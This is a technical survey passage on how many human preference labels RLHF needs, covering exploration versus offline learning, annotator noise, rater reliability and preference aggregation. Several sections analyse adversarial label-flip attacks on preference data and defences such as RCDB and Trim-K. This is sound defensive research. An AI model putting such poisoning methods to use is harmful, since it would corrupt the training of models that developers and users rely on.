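Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their algorithm would match a billion offline labels. They fit a curve to each algorithm's win rate after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between the algorithms. To find how many offline labels match n exploration labels, set the two curves equal:

offline labels = a_offline × (n / a_exploration)^(b_exploration / b_offline)

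The projection depends on the ratio of the two exponents. It matches a 50-fold increase in exploration labels, from 20,000 to a million, with a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels, from 200,000 to a billion, so the ratio must be log(5,000)/log(50), or about 2.2.

The table shows what would happen if the ratio changed beyond 20,000 labels.

| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels matched by a million exploration labels | Gain |
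|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 |

A modest error in the fit would change the answer. If the true offline exponent is 20% higher than the fitted one, the ratio drops to 1.8 and the gain to about 240. The published fit doesn't include the values of a and b or their margins of error, so it's hard to judge how likely an error of this size is.

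The experiment covers a much shorter range of labels than the projection. With a ratio of 2.2 and a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, the two curves cross at roughly 3,000 labels, so the measured advantage grows over less than a tenfold increase in labels. The projection extends that range by another factor of 50 and, on the offline side, reaches 5,000 times the number of training prompts.

The formula also assumes that both algorithms eventually win every comparison. This can't be right for prompts with short, definite answers, because the simulator gives each model a 50% chance of winning when both give the same correct answer. If a tenth of prompts were like this, the win rate could never exceed 95%. The projection could also be too low, since offline training might level off at a lower win rate however many labels it used. The gain would then be infinite, but it would be a poor measure of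 how much better the exploring model's responses were.

At two minutes per label, a billion labels would take 33 million hours, or about 17,000 working years, so nobody will check the offline half of the projection with human labels. A million labels would take about 17 working years, and Meta collected more than a million for Llama 2. It is therefore feasible to test whether exploration keeps improving up to a million labels, and doing so would be more informative than extending the curves.

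### Do more labels keep helping?

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons and found that doubling the labels raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%. Doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. If each doubling of the labels kept adding 1.1%, another 5% would take about 1.5 million labels, 23 times as many as the largest set. Accuracy would probably level off before then, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model was already nearly as accurate as a single annotator.

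Meta reports that the accuracy of its reward models for Llama 2 was still rising as it collected more data. On Meta's own helpfulness test data, the final helpfulness model predicted 63% of annotators' choices correctly. It predicted 81% correctly when annotators had called one response significantly better, but only 55% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A low average can therefore reflect many near-ties in the test set, and more labels can't make annotators' choices between equally good responses predictable.

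The number of labels needed also depends on the task. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, people found text from models trained on 5,000 and 20,000 labels about equally good. For summaries, the results were too noisy to show a clear trend. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of cases, but beat the one trained on 30,000 in only 40%.

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts, using a reward model they had already trained. Scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept rising. Asghari and colleagues cite the study as evidence that current RLHF gains little from much more preference data. But the prompts needed no new human labels, so the experiment doesn't show what more labels would have done.

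*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly reports that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained model worse, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

Hou and colleagues found that the reward model improved when they trained it on more data. The data were solutions to 11,000 maths questions, each labelled correct or incorrect. When the reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers, its picks improved almost in proportion to the number of training questions. For a dataset of a given size, more questions helped more than more solutions per question. This suggests labelling responses to new prompts rather than more responses to old ones, though the result may not carry over from correctness to preferences. On a test of general chat, a larger reward model led to a worse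 policy, and Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference data.

The plateau in prompts still matters for DeepMind's comparison. If the offline policy stopped improving because of how it was trained, and not because the reward model lacked labels, then some of the tenfold gain is due to better optimisation. Training a policy offline directly on the simulator's reward, which requires no labels, would show how far the offline procedure can get. Ziegler and colleagues ran a control of this kind with a simulated preference for positive text and found that 20,000 to 60,000 queries gave nearly the same result as direct access to the reward.

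### Simulated annotators and human ones

As in the SE-POPO experiments, a reward model supplied all the labels. DeepMind's was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma 9B, and was trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a win probability with the Bradley-Terry model, and used that probability to draw the preferred response at random. The labels were therefore noisy, but the noise followed the same Bradley-Terry model that the learner used. The experiments did not simulate lapses of attention, groups of annotators with different preferences, or changes in taste over time.

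The same simulator supplied the labels and scored the final models. If the learner exploits errors in its own reward model, the simulator's scores can reveal this, because the simulator is a separate model. But if the simulator's preferences differ from people's, the learner adopts the simulator's preferences and scores well for doing so. Stiennon and colleagues found such a difference in their own reward model. They had people edit summaries to improve them, then looked at the edits that also made the summaries shorter. Human judges preferred these shorter versions 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred them only 63% of the time. A policy trained and tested on this reward model would appear to improve as its summaries became too long.

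Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with simulated ones. On robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. They list mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven rate of labeling among the likely causes of the weaker results. On two tasks, human labels worked better than simulated ones because people rewarded partial progress, such as overtaking other cars in a racing game.

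If human labels are worth half as much to both learners, the exploring learner needs 40,000 labels instead of 20,000 and the offline learner needs 400,000 instead of 200,000, so the gain is still tenfold. The gain would shrink if human errors hurt the exploring learner more. This could happen because that learner selects pairs on which its heads disagree, and people might find some of those pairs hard to judge too. Zhou and Biyik's active learners, for example, lost their advantage over random selection when crowdworkers supplied the labels.

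Human choices also depart from the simulator's formula in ways that more noise wouldn't reproduce:

- People often have no preference. In MultiPref, the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used to study response times, 26% of judgements were ties. A developer who discards ties at that rate needs 27,000 judgements to get 20,000 labels.
- The Bradley-Terry model follows from an axiom about choice that, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, fails in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous responses. When the paper models OpenAI's summary data, it lets the win probability depend on the labeller, on which summary came first and on how closely related the two sources are. The last of these could matter for online learning, where both responses come from the same model.
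- Some answers may not reflect a stable preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

AI judges don't always agree with people or with each other. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four models and three people compare the same 150 pairs of responses without knowing which system had written which. The most common verdict made up 63% of the models' majority votes, but only 51% and 55% of the votes cast by two of the people. Taking a majority removes some individual noise, which may explain part of the difference. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked public preference datasets with an independent reward model, which scored the rejected response higher in a noticeable share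 of pairs. Either the labels or the reward model could have been wrong in those pairs.

Running DeepMind's algorithm with people would also be difficult in practice, because labels would go straight into training. Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to maintain quality this way. By the time they identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's labels. This approach also made their software more complicated, and an error in one part could stop the whole run. The labelling itself would take only about ten hours with 64 annotators working in parallel at two minutes per label, since 20,000 labels in batches of 64 mean about 313 updates. Generating responses and updating the models would add to that time.

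They recommended larger batches as a compromise. Stiennon and colleagues, who included some of the same people, switched to that approach, trained the labellers and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. Meta's weekly schedule for Llama 2 allowed similar checks between updates. DeepMind's periodic method is closer to these schedules because it updates the policy only every 25,600 labels, so it would not have made its first update by the time the exploring learner reached 20,000.

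Asghari and colleagues say they do not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results, so an independent team would have to fill in choices such as the size of the nudge. A convincing trial would have human annotators label pairs from both the exploring and the offline learner, and have different people judge the final models. Even 20,000 labels for each learner would show whether the exploring learner keeps its lead with human annotators.

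## How do random and malicious labelling errors change the guarantees?

The simulated annotator in Google DeepMind's experiment sometimes picked the response with the lower reward, but only as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. People also misread responses, lose concentration and click the wrong button. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model to describe how people choose, then adds a second source of noise, in which distraction or tampering reverses some of their choices.

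The flip rate, rho, is the probability of such a reversal. If annotators prefer A with probability p, the recorded label favours A with probability

(1 − rho) × p + rho × (1 − p) = rho + (1 − 2 × rho) × p

At a reward gap of 5, a flip rate of 0.1 lowers the better response's share of wins from 99.3% to 89.5%. At a flip rate of 0.5, either response is equally likely to win, whatever the reward gap.

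### What random flips cost

The Fisher information in a label is the squared slope of the win probability divided by the variance of the label. Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2 × rho. Near a tie the variance stays at 1/4, so the information falls by a factor of (1 − 2 × rho)² and the developer needs 1/(1 − 2 × rho)² times as many labels. At wider gaps the variance rises too, and the multiplier becomes

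1 + rho × (1 − rho) / ((1 − 2 × rho)² × p × (1 − p))

| Flip rate | Multiplier at a tie | At a gap of 2 | At a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 58 | 900 |

Random flips make wide gaps harder to measure than narrow ones, because the size of a wide gap shows only in how often the worse response wins. At a gap of 5, the worse response genuinely wins 0.7% of the time, and a flip rate of 0.1 adds fourteen times as many false wins. Measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.5 then takes about 13,000 labels instead of 600. Finding out which response is better still takes few labels, 12 instead of 6.

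Flips also make the worst-case label count grow as kappa² instead of kappa. The slower growth depends on labels being nearly noiseless where the logistic curve is flat, and with flips the noise never disappears. For ten features and an error of 0.5, the large-sample formula gave 6,000 labels at an R_max of 5 and 880,000 at an R_max of 10. A flip rate of 0.1 raises these counts to 130,000 and 2.7 billion. Faury and colleagues' bound for logistic bandits keeps kappa out of its leading term by relying on the same low noise, so its proof no longer applies.

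### The bias that remains when the model ignores flips

Those multipliers assume that the learner accounts for flipped labels. A learner that fits the plain Bradley-Terry model without doing so converges to the wrong gap. The table shows the estimates after unlimited labels at a flip rate of 0.1. Its last column uses label smoothing, a common remedy for noisy labels that trains the model to assign the recorded winner a probability of 90% instead of 100%.

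| True gap | Estimate from the plain model | Estimate with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.52 |

Each pair keeps its order, but the trade-offs between features change. Suppose accuracy is worth 5 and each of three improvements in brevity is worth 1, so accuracy should outweigh all three together. If annotators compare only pairs that differ in one of these respects, the plain model assigns 2.14 to accuracy and a total of 2.33 to the three improvements, and a policy trained on it favours the brief, inaccurate response.

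Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias with a corrected version of the DPO loss:

corrected loss = ((1 − rho) × loss on the recorded label − rho × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2 × rho)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and the model already gives A a 99.3% chance of winning. DPO widens the gap in favour of the recorded winner with a force equal to the probability that the model gives the recorded loser, which is 0.7% if the label is recorded correctly and 99.3% if it is flipped.

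- With plain DPO, a correct record pushes towards A with a force of 0.007, and a flipped record pushes towards B with a force of 0.993. At a flip rate of 0.1, the average push is 0.093 towards B.
- The corrected loss adds rho/(1 − 2 × rho), or 0.125, to both forces. They become 0.132 towards A and 1.118 towards B, and the average push is 0.007 towards A, exactly as with clean labels.

Label smoothing subtracts 0.1 from both forces, which explains why its estimates are even lower than the plain model's.

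The correction works on average over many labels. On any single pair, the gradient that widens the gap between the two responses' scores never falls below 0.125 in size, so a network flexible enough to fit each pair separately could widen the gaps without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem avoids this by capping the norm of the weight vector.

For linear features that the reference policy covers well, they prove that the policy's shortfall is of order sqrt(d/n)/(1 − 2 × rho), times factors for kappa and coverage. The number of labels needed therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2 × rho)², as it does near a tie. The theorem gives no larger multiplier for wide gaps because, like Zhu and colleagues' bound, it already allows for labels as noisy as coin tosses at every gap. This makes its label count much higher even for clean labels, so flips add relatively little.

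The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the flip rate rho. When the gap is wide, a small error in rho can change the estimated gap a lot. If the true gap is 5 and the true flip rate is 0.1, the better response wins 89.5% of the labels. A learner that assumes a flip rate of 0.09 estimates a gap of 4.0, and one that assumes 0.105 estimates 7.7. When the two responses are nearly tied, errors of this size barely change the estimate.

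### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss on GPT-2-large, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. After removing pairs with nearly equal scores, they used 10,000 pairs for training and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. A sentiment classifier scored the results between 0 and 1.

| Training | Score with direct preference optimisation | Score with a separate reward model |
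|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flipped labels, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best both times. Label smoothing did worse than the plain loss in DPO, consistent with the bias calculation, but better in reward model training, perhaps because it also discourages overfitting.

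This test suits the correction unusually well because the learner knew the flip rate and a classifier determined one right answer for every pair. The task was also easy. By the near-tie formula, 10,000 labels with a flip rate of 0.4 contain as much information as 400 clean ones, which was enough to match training on clean data.

They also trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues without adding any flips. They tried four values of rho and kept 0.1, which predicted held-out labels best. With Llama-2-7B, the corrected loss raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51% over the starting model's, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for label smoothing. AI models judged the responses, and the paper gives no margins of error. The result doesn't show that a tenth of Anthropic's labels are wrong, because the extra constant push could help for other reasons.

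Later experiments often use the same kind of noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls it standard to swap the winner and loser in a fixed share of pairs, chosen at random. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also tests noise that flips close comparisons more often than clear ones, and reports that its method tolerates both kinds. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content.

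Real errors can also consistently favour one kind of response. Suppose that on 20% of pairs, an annotator picks the longer response without reading either. If two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time, which looks like a reward gap of 0.41. Random flips would have kept the win rate at 50%, and a correction designed for them can't remove this bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and directional in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

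### Why agreement rates don't reveal the flip rate

A developer might hope to estimate rho from how often annotators agree. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way of generating preference data, people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples when they could choose A, B or a tie. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites older rates of 76% for OpenAI's screened annotators and 63% for Anthropic's annotators. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% for InstructGPT.

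Suppose every pair has one right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability rho. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − rho)² + rho² = 0.73

This gives a flip rate of 16%. But the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model produces the same rate without any such errors if every pair has a reward gap of 1.65. Mixtures of the two explanations fit equally well.

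| Flip rate | Reward gap that gives 73% agreement | How often the best policy picks the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 88% |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 92% |
| 0.16 | No upper limit | 100% |

The last column assumes an eta of 1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often. The labels look the same in every row, but the policy the developer should train differs. By the same calculation, 63% agreement fits either a flip rate of 25% or a gap of 1.1.

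Screening annotators makes the rates still harder to interpret. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to reject applicants for InstructGPT's annotation team who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This removes careless applicants, but also careful ones who hold different opinions.

Comparisons with an obvious answer would help separate the explanations. At a flip rate of 0.1, two annotators agree at most 82% of the time, even if one response is plainly nonsense, whereas without flips their agreement on such pairs approaches 100%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists tasks with known answers among the standard ways to monitor annotators, though it argues that existing methods have trouble with preference data. Such tasks can expose someone who clicks at random, but measuring an annotator's error rate precisely takes many of them. If a person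 errs on 10% of obvious pairs, 50 test questions measure that rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to half a point, the precision that mattered at a gap of 5, takes 3,600 questions.

High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time and with people up to 90.3% of the time. *TaP* treats the agreement with people as evidence that the models' labels reflect human preferences. Agreement among models is weaker evidence, because similar models can make the same mistakes.

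### Estimating each rater's competence

If at least three people label the same pairs, a developer can estimate their individual flip rates without knowing any right answers. If we again assume that each pair has one right answer and that errors are independent, raters 1 and 2 agree with probability (1 + a₁ × a₂)/2, where aᵢ = 1 − 2 × rhoᵢ and rhoᵢ is rater i's flip rate.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cem on 58%, and Ben and Cem on 56%. The products of their a values are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ann's a is therefore sqrt(0.48 × 0.16/0.12) = 0.8, which means a flip rate of 10%. Ben's flip rate is 20% and Cem's is 40%. The solution also assumes that most raters are right more often than not, since reversing everyone's labels would leave the agreement rates unchanged.

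*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) extends this idea to larger groups. It alternates between inferring the true preference for each pair from the current reliability scores and rescoring the annotators against these inferred preferences. It then gives the more reliable judgements more weight in training.

Near a tie, a label's information is proportional to a², so one of Ann's labels carries as much information as 16 of Cem's. If each person supplies a third of the labels, weighting them this way requires 18% fewer labels than pooling them with a correct average flip rate. The reduction is larger when some raters click at random. If half the labels are clean and half are coin tosses, knowing which are clean cuts the number needed by half.

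Several studies model competence as a scale factor, multiplying the reward gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator before converting it into a win probability, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A rater with a reliability of 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time at a gap of 1 and 99.3% of the time at a gap of 10. A rater with a flip rate of 0.1 picks it 68% of the time at a gap of 1, but never more than 90% of the time, however large the gap. The scale factor therefore better describes raters who struggle with close comparisons, and the flip rate better describes raters whose attention wanders. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scale factor together with the rewards. The labels determine only relative reliability, because doubling everyone's reliability and halving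 all the rewards gives the same probabilities.

Estimates of each rater's calibration are unreliable when there are few labels per person. *PEBS* (2026) applies a standard statistical remedy, pulling each estimate towards the group's average. This requires a stable identifier for each rater, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets do not reliably include one.

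*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses estimates of rater competence in online learning. The learner forms initial beliefs about the reward from an offline dataset labelled by raters of varying competence, then explores. In simulations, modelling the raters' competence significantly reduced regret.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, also distinguish how consistently a rater applies their beliefs from how accurate those beliefs are. Consistency can be estimated by maximum likelihood, or more simply from how evenly the actions in the offline data are spread, since an erratic rater leaves more uniform data. But they explain that accuracy can't be estimated from one dataset, because it contains only one draw of the rater's beliefs. A person who consistently holds a false belief therefore looks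 as competent as one who is right. The paper's simulations suggest that the algorithm tolerates a wrong guess about the accuracy of the rater's beliefs.

### An adversary who chooses which labels to flip

Under random flips, the truly preferred option in each pair still receives most of the labels, whereas an attacker can concentrate flips where they do the most damage. Di and colleagues consider an adversary who sees the learner's chosen pair and the true label before deciding whether to reverse that label, and who can make at most C reversals in T rounds.

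Di and colleagues respond with uncertainty weighting. A label about an unfamiliar kind of response can change the estimate a great deal, so it is also the most useful one to corrupt. Their algorithm, RCDB, limits its influence:

1. It estimates the weights of the reward from the labels so far, some of which count for less than a full label.
2. It shows the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between them.
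3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, alpha, the new label gets a weight of 1. Otherwise its weight is alpha divided by the uncertainty.

Each false label can therefore shift the estimate by at most alpha, measured on the confidence set's scale. RCDB sets alpha in proportion to sqrt(d)/C, so all C false labels together shift it by at most about sqrt(d). The confidence set already allows for that much ordinary noise.

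Suppose an attacker flips 1% of 100,000 labels, there are ten features, and kappa and the other constants are 1. Then C is 1,000 and alpha is 0.0032. If each comparison concerns one feature and the labels are spread evenly, every feature gets 10,000 labels. The first label for a feature has a weight of about 0.003, and the last has 0.05. Together, the 10,000 labels count as about 280, so the uncertainty about each feature's coefficient is 0.06 instead of 0.01. The learner discounts genuine labels this heavily because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

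For any link curve with a smallest slope of 1/kappa, the regret is at most of order

kappa × (d × sqrt(T) + d × C)

In the example, d × sqrt(T) is 3,200 and d × C is 10,000, so the flips account for most of the bound. The second term is larger than the first whenever C exceeds sqrt(T), which is 316 labels here, or 0.3% of the total. If the attacker flips a fixed share of labels, C grows in proportion to T, and the guaranteed shortfall per round does not shrink as T grows. If the same 1% of labels were flipped at random, the number of labels needed near a tie would rise by only 4%.

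Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every curve. A simple case suggests why the number of flips is multiplied by d. Suppose one of d unrelated kinds of response is better than the rest, and the adversary reverses enough of its wins to make it look ordinary. Any of the d kinds could be the one the adversary is hiding, so the learner has to test each of them until the adversary's budget of flips would have run out.

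The lower bound does not apply to the Bradley-Terry model because the hard problem in its proof uses a curve with the same slope everywhere. A second version of RCDB has a regret bound for that model with three terms. B is the maximum length of the weights, or R_max/2. The table again assumes ten features and 1,000 flips in 100,000 rounds, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Term | R_max = 1 | R_max = 5 |
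|---|---|---|
| d × B^1.5 × sqrt(T) | 1,100 | 12,500 |
| d × B × kappa × C | 25,000 | 3.8 million |
| d² × B² × (kappa² + B × kappa) | 700 | 14 million |
| Largest possible regret | 200,000 | 1 million |

When R_max is 5, the bound guarantees nothing. Kappa remains in the term with C because the adversary can wait for comparisons on the flat part of the curve, where the learner's estimates are most vulnerable. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) studies a harder problem, in which an adversary has the same kind of budget and labels also arrive late.

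The developer has to know C to set alpha in RCDB. If they set alpha for a tolerance higher than the true C, the bound holds with the tolerance in place of C. If the true number of flips exceeds the tolerance, the bound allows regret to grow in proportion to T. A tolerance of sqrt(T) leaves the usual rate intact, but the share of labels it covers falls from 0.3% at 100,000 labels to 0.03% at 10 million. Di and colleagues cite a proof that, against such an adversary, no algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean labels can also keep regret below order T when C is of order sqrt(T) or more.

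### Adversaries who can't see the learner's choice

The trade-off disappears if the adversary must act before it knows which responses the learner will pick. For numerical rewards with linear features, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a bound of order d × sqrt(T) + d^1.5 × C that holds even if the learner doesn't know C, provided the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution.

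Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, obtain a smaller penalty for comparisons. Their learner chooses among K fixed responses to a single prompt, without features. It needs no reward function, but one response must beat each of the others more than half the time. Two copies of a standard bandit algorithm each pick one response at random, favouring those that have won often, and each copy treats a lost comparison as a cost. The expected regret, in win probability, is at most

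sum over the other responses of (4 × log(T) + 12)/(margin) + 4 × log(T) + 1/(smallest margin) + 1.5 × sqrt(K) + 8 + 2 × C

With ten responses, 100,000 rounds and a best response that beats every rival 70% of the time, the bound without flips is about 2,700. A C of 1,000 adds 2,000. The total of 4,700 includes every constant and is well below the 20,000 that a learner would lose by never showing the best response. An earlier bound by Agarwal and colleagues contains a term of order K² × C/(smallest margin), where a response's margin is how far the best response's win rate against it exceeds 50%. That term is 500,000 here.

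This C measures something different from the C in Di and colleagues' bound. Saha and Gaillard count every corrupted outcome between the best response and a rival in each round, including comparisons that the learner never makes. Corrupting the best response's outcomes against all nine rivals in one round can therefore add nine to C, while Di and colleagues' adversary adds only one by flipping a label that it knows the learner will see. The bound of 2 × C therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound of d × C.

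Saha and Gaillard also tested their algorithm with 20% and 40% of labels flipped at random. Every algorithm did worse as the flip rate rose, but theirs had the lowest regret. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at these rates, because 2 × C alone exceeds the largest possible loss. The learner still made progress because random flips shrink all the margins by the same factor and keep the best response first.

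### Attacks on a fixed dataset

An attacker can also alter an offline dataset before training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, show that in DPO with linear features, flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by a fixed amount. The amount is proportional to the distance between the two responses' features, so a developer can compute the potential damage from every flip before training. Their two methods use these values without trying to identify the false labels. If an attacker may have flipped up to K labels, Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest potential damage, and Soft-Trim-K gives such pairs less weight.

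The pairs that could do the most damage also tend to be the most informative, so removing them biases the result even if nobody has attacked the data. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs have a potential damage of 2 and the rest have 0.2. Without a defence, 1,000 flips can shift the average gradient by at most 0.020. With Trim-K, the surviving flips can shift it by at most 0.002, but Yang and colleagues' formula adds 0.022 for the lost information, for a total of 0.024. Their closed-form bound is never smaller than the bound for doing nothing, because it includes the full potential damage of the removed pairs. Trimming provably helps only if the remaining pairs point in nearly the same direction as the full clean dataset, and the developer can't check that without clean labels.

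In Yang and colleagues' experiments on three preference datasets, Trim-K helped most when the attacker concentrated on the pairs with the highest potential damage. Soft-Trim-K kept more of the genuine information and gave a more gradual trade-off. Most experiments used policies with linear features, and the experiments with nonlinear policies were small and preliminary.

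## What do more labels achieve when annotators disagree?

Flipped labels obscure a preference that annotators share. Annotators can also want different things, and then the pooled labels can mislead even if everyone labels honestly. A developer can't measure either problem from agreement rates alone.

Suppose 70% of annotators favour response A over response B by a reward gap of 1, and 30% favour B by a gap of 5. The majority picks A 73.1% of the time and the minority 0.7% of the time, so A wins 51.4% of the pooled labels, and a reward model fitted to these labels puts A ahead by 0.055. But B is ahead on average reward, by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. The minority's gap is five times as large as the majority's but counts only about twice as much in the labels, because it moves the win rate 49 points away from an even split instead of 23.

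A developer who wants the highest average reward does worse with more labels, because B is less likely to come out ahead by chance. This happens about 39% of the time with 100 labels and 0.3% of the time with 10,000.

### Why one reward can't fit everyone

With only two responses, some reward gap always fits the pooled win rate, but with three or more, the Bradley-Terry model may not fit all the pooled win rates at once. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B by a reward gap of 5 and B to C by another 5, while the other half are indifferent. A beats B, and B beats C, in about 75% of the pooled labels. These are odds of about 3 to 1, so the model implies that A beats C with odds of about 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The actual figure is about 75%, because the indifferent half splits evenly on that pair too.

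Every annotator here follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the population as a whole doesn't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't, in general, represent a mixture of such models. Maximum likelihood still returns a reward function, but no reward function can fit all of the population's win rates, so the result is a compromise between them.

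### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies this compromise by proving that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to score every response separately.

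The Borda count can favour a response that few people feel strongly about. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

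The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count.

The result also depends on which responses annotators compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups. The first group's rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. Even with unlimited labels, DPO ranks response 2 above response 1 if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but reverses that order if response 3 makes up 4%. They also estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. By changing how often each answer option appears in comparisons, they could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

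Pooling labels is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average reward rank responses the same way if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. These assumptions exclude cases like the 70/30 example, where a minority cares intensely about one response.

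Distributional preference learning is meant to detect disagreement in anonymous labels. It fits a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. Its developers tested it on Anthropic's dialogues, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The response text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two.

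They then scored each response near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises disagreement. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The cautious version did so for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. However, Shirali and colleagues prove that most practical fitting methods can't consistently estimate from anonymous labels how much reward gaps vary between people. The fitted spread therefore depends on the assumed form of the distribution.

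### How much average reward pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion, the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the trained policy. It takes the worst case over all populations, with unlimited labels and every person's rewards between 0 and R_max. In the 70/30 example, if each group gives its less preferred response a reward of 0, A averages 0.7 and B averages 1.5, so choosing A gives a ratio of 2.1.

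Some distortion is unavoidable if each person supplies one label. Suppose 10% of annotators favour response A over every alternative by 5 units of reward, the other 90% favour every alternative over A by 0.22, and nobody distinguishes between the alternatives. A's average reward is 0.5 and each alternative's is 0.2, but every comparison splits 50/50, so no method can find A.

With many possible responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

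(R_max/2) × (1 + exp(−R_max)) / (1 − exp(−R_max))

This is the logistic curve's slope at a gap of 0 divided by its average slope between 0 and R_max. If the curve were a straight line, the ratio would be 1 and one could recover the average reward from pooled win rates. For a pooled reward model without a KL penalty, a proven upper bound is the square of this ratio.

| R_max | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a pooled reward model |
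|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

With a finite number of annotators, n, the guarantees include an additional error that shrinks roughly as 1/sqrt(n). More labels reduce this error but don't change the distortion.

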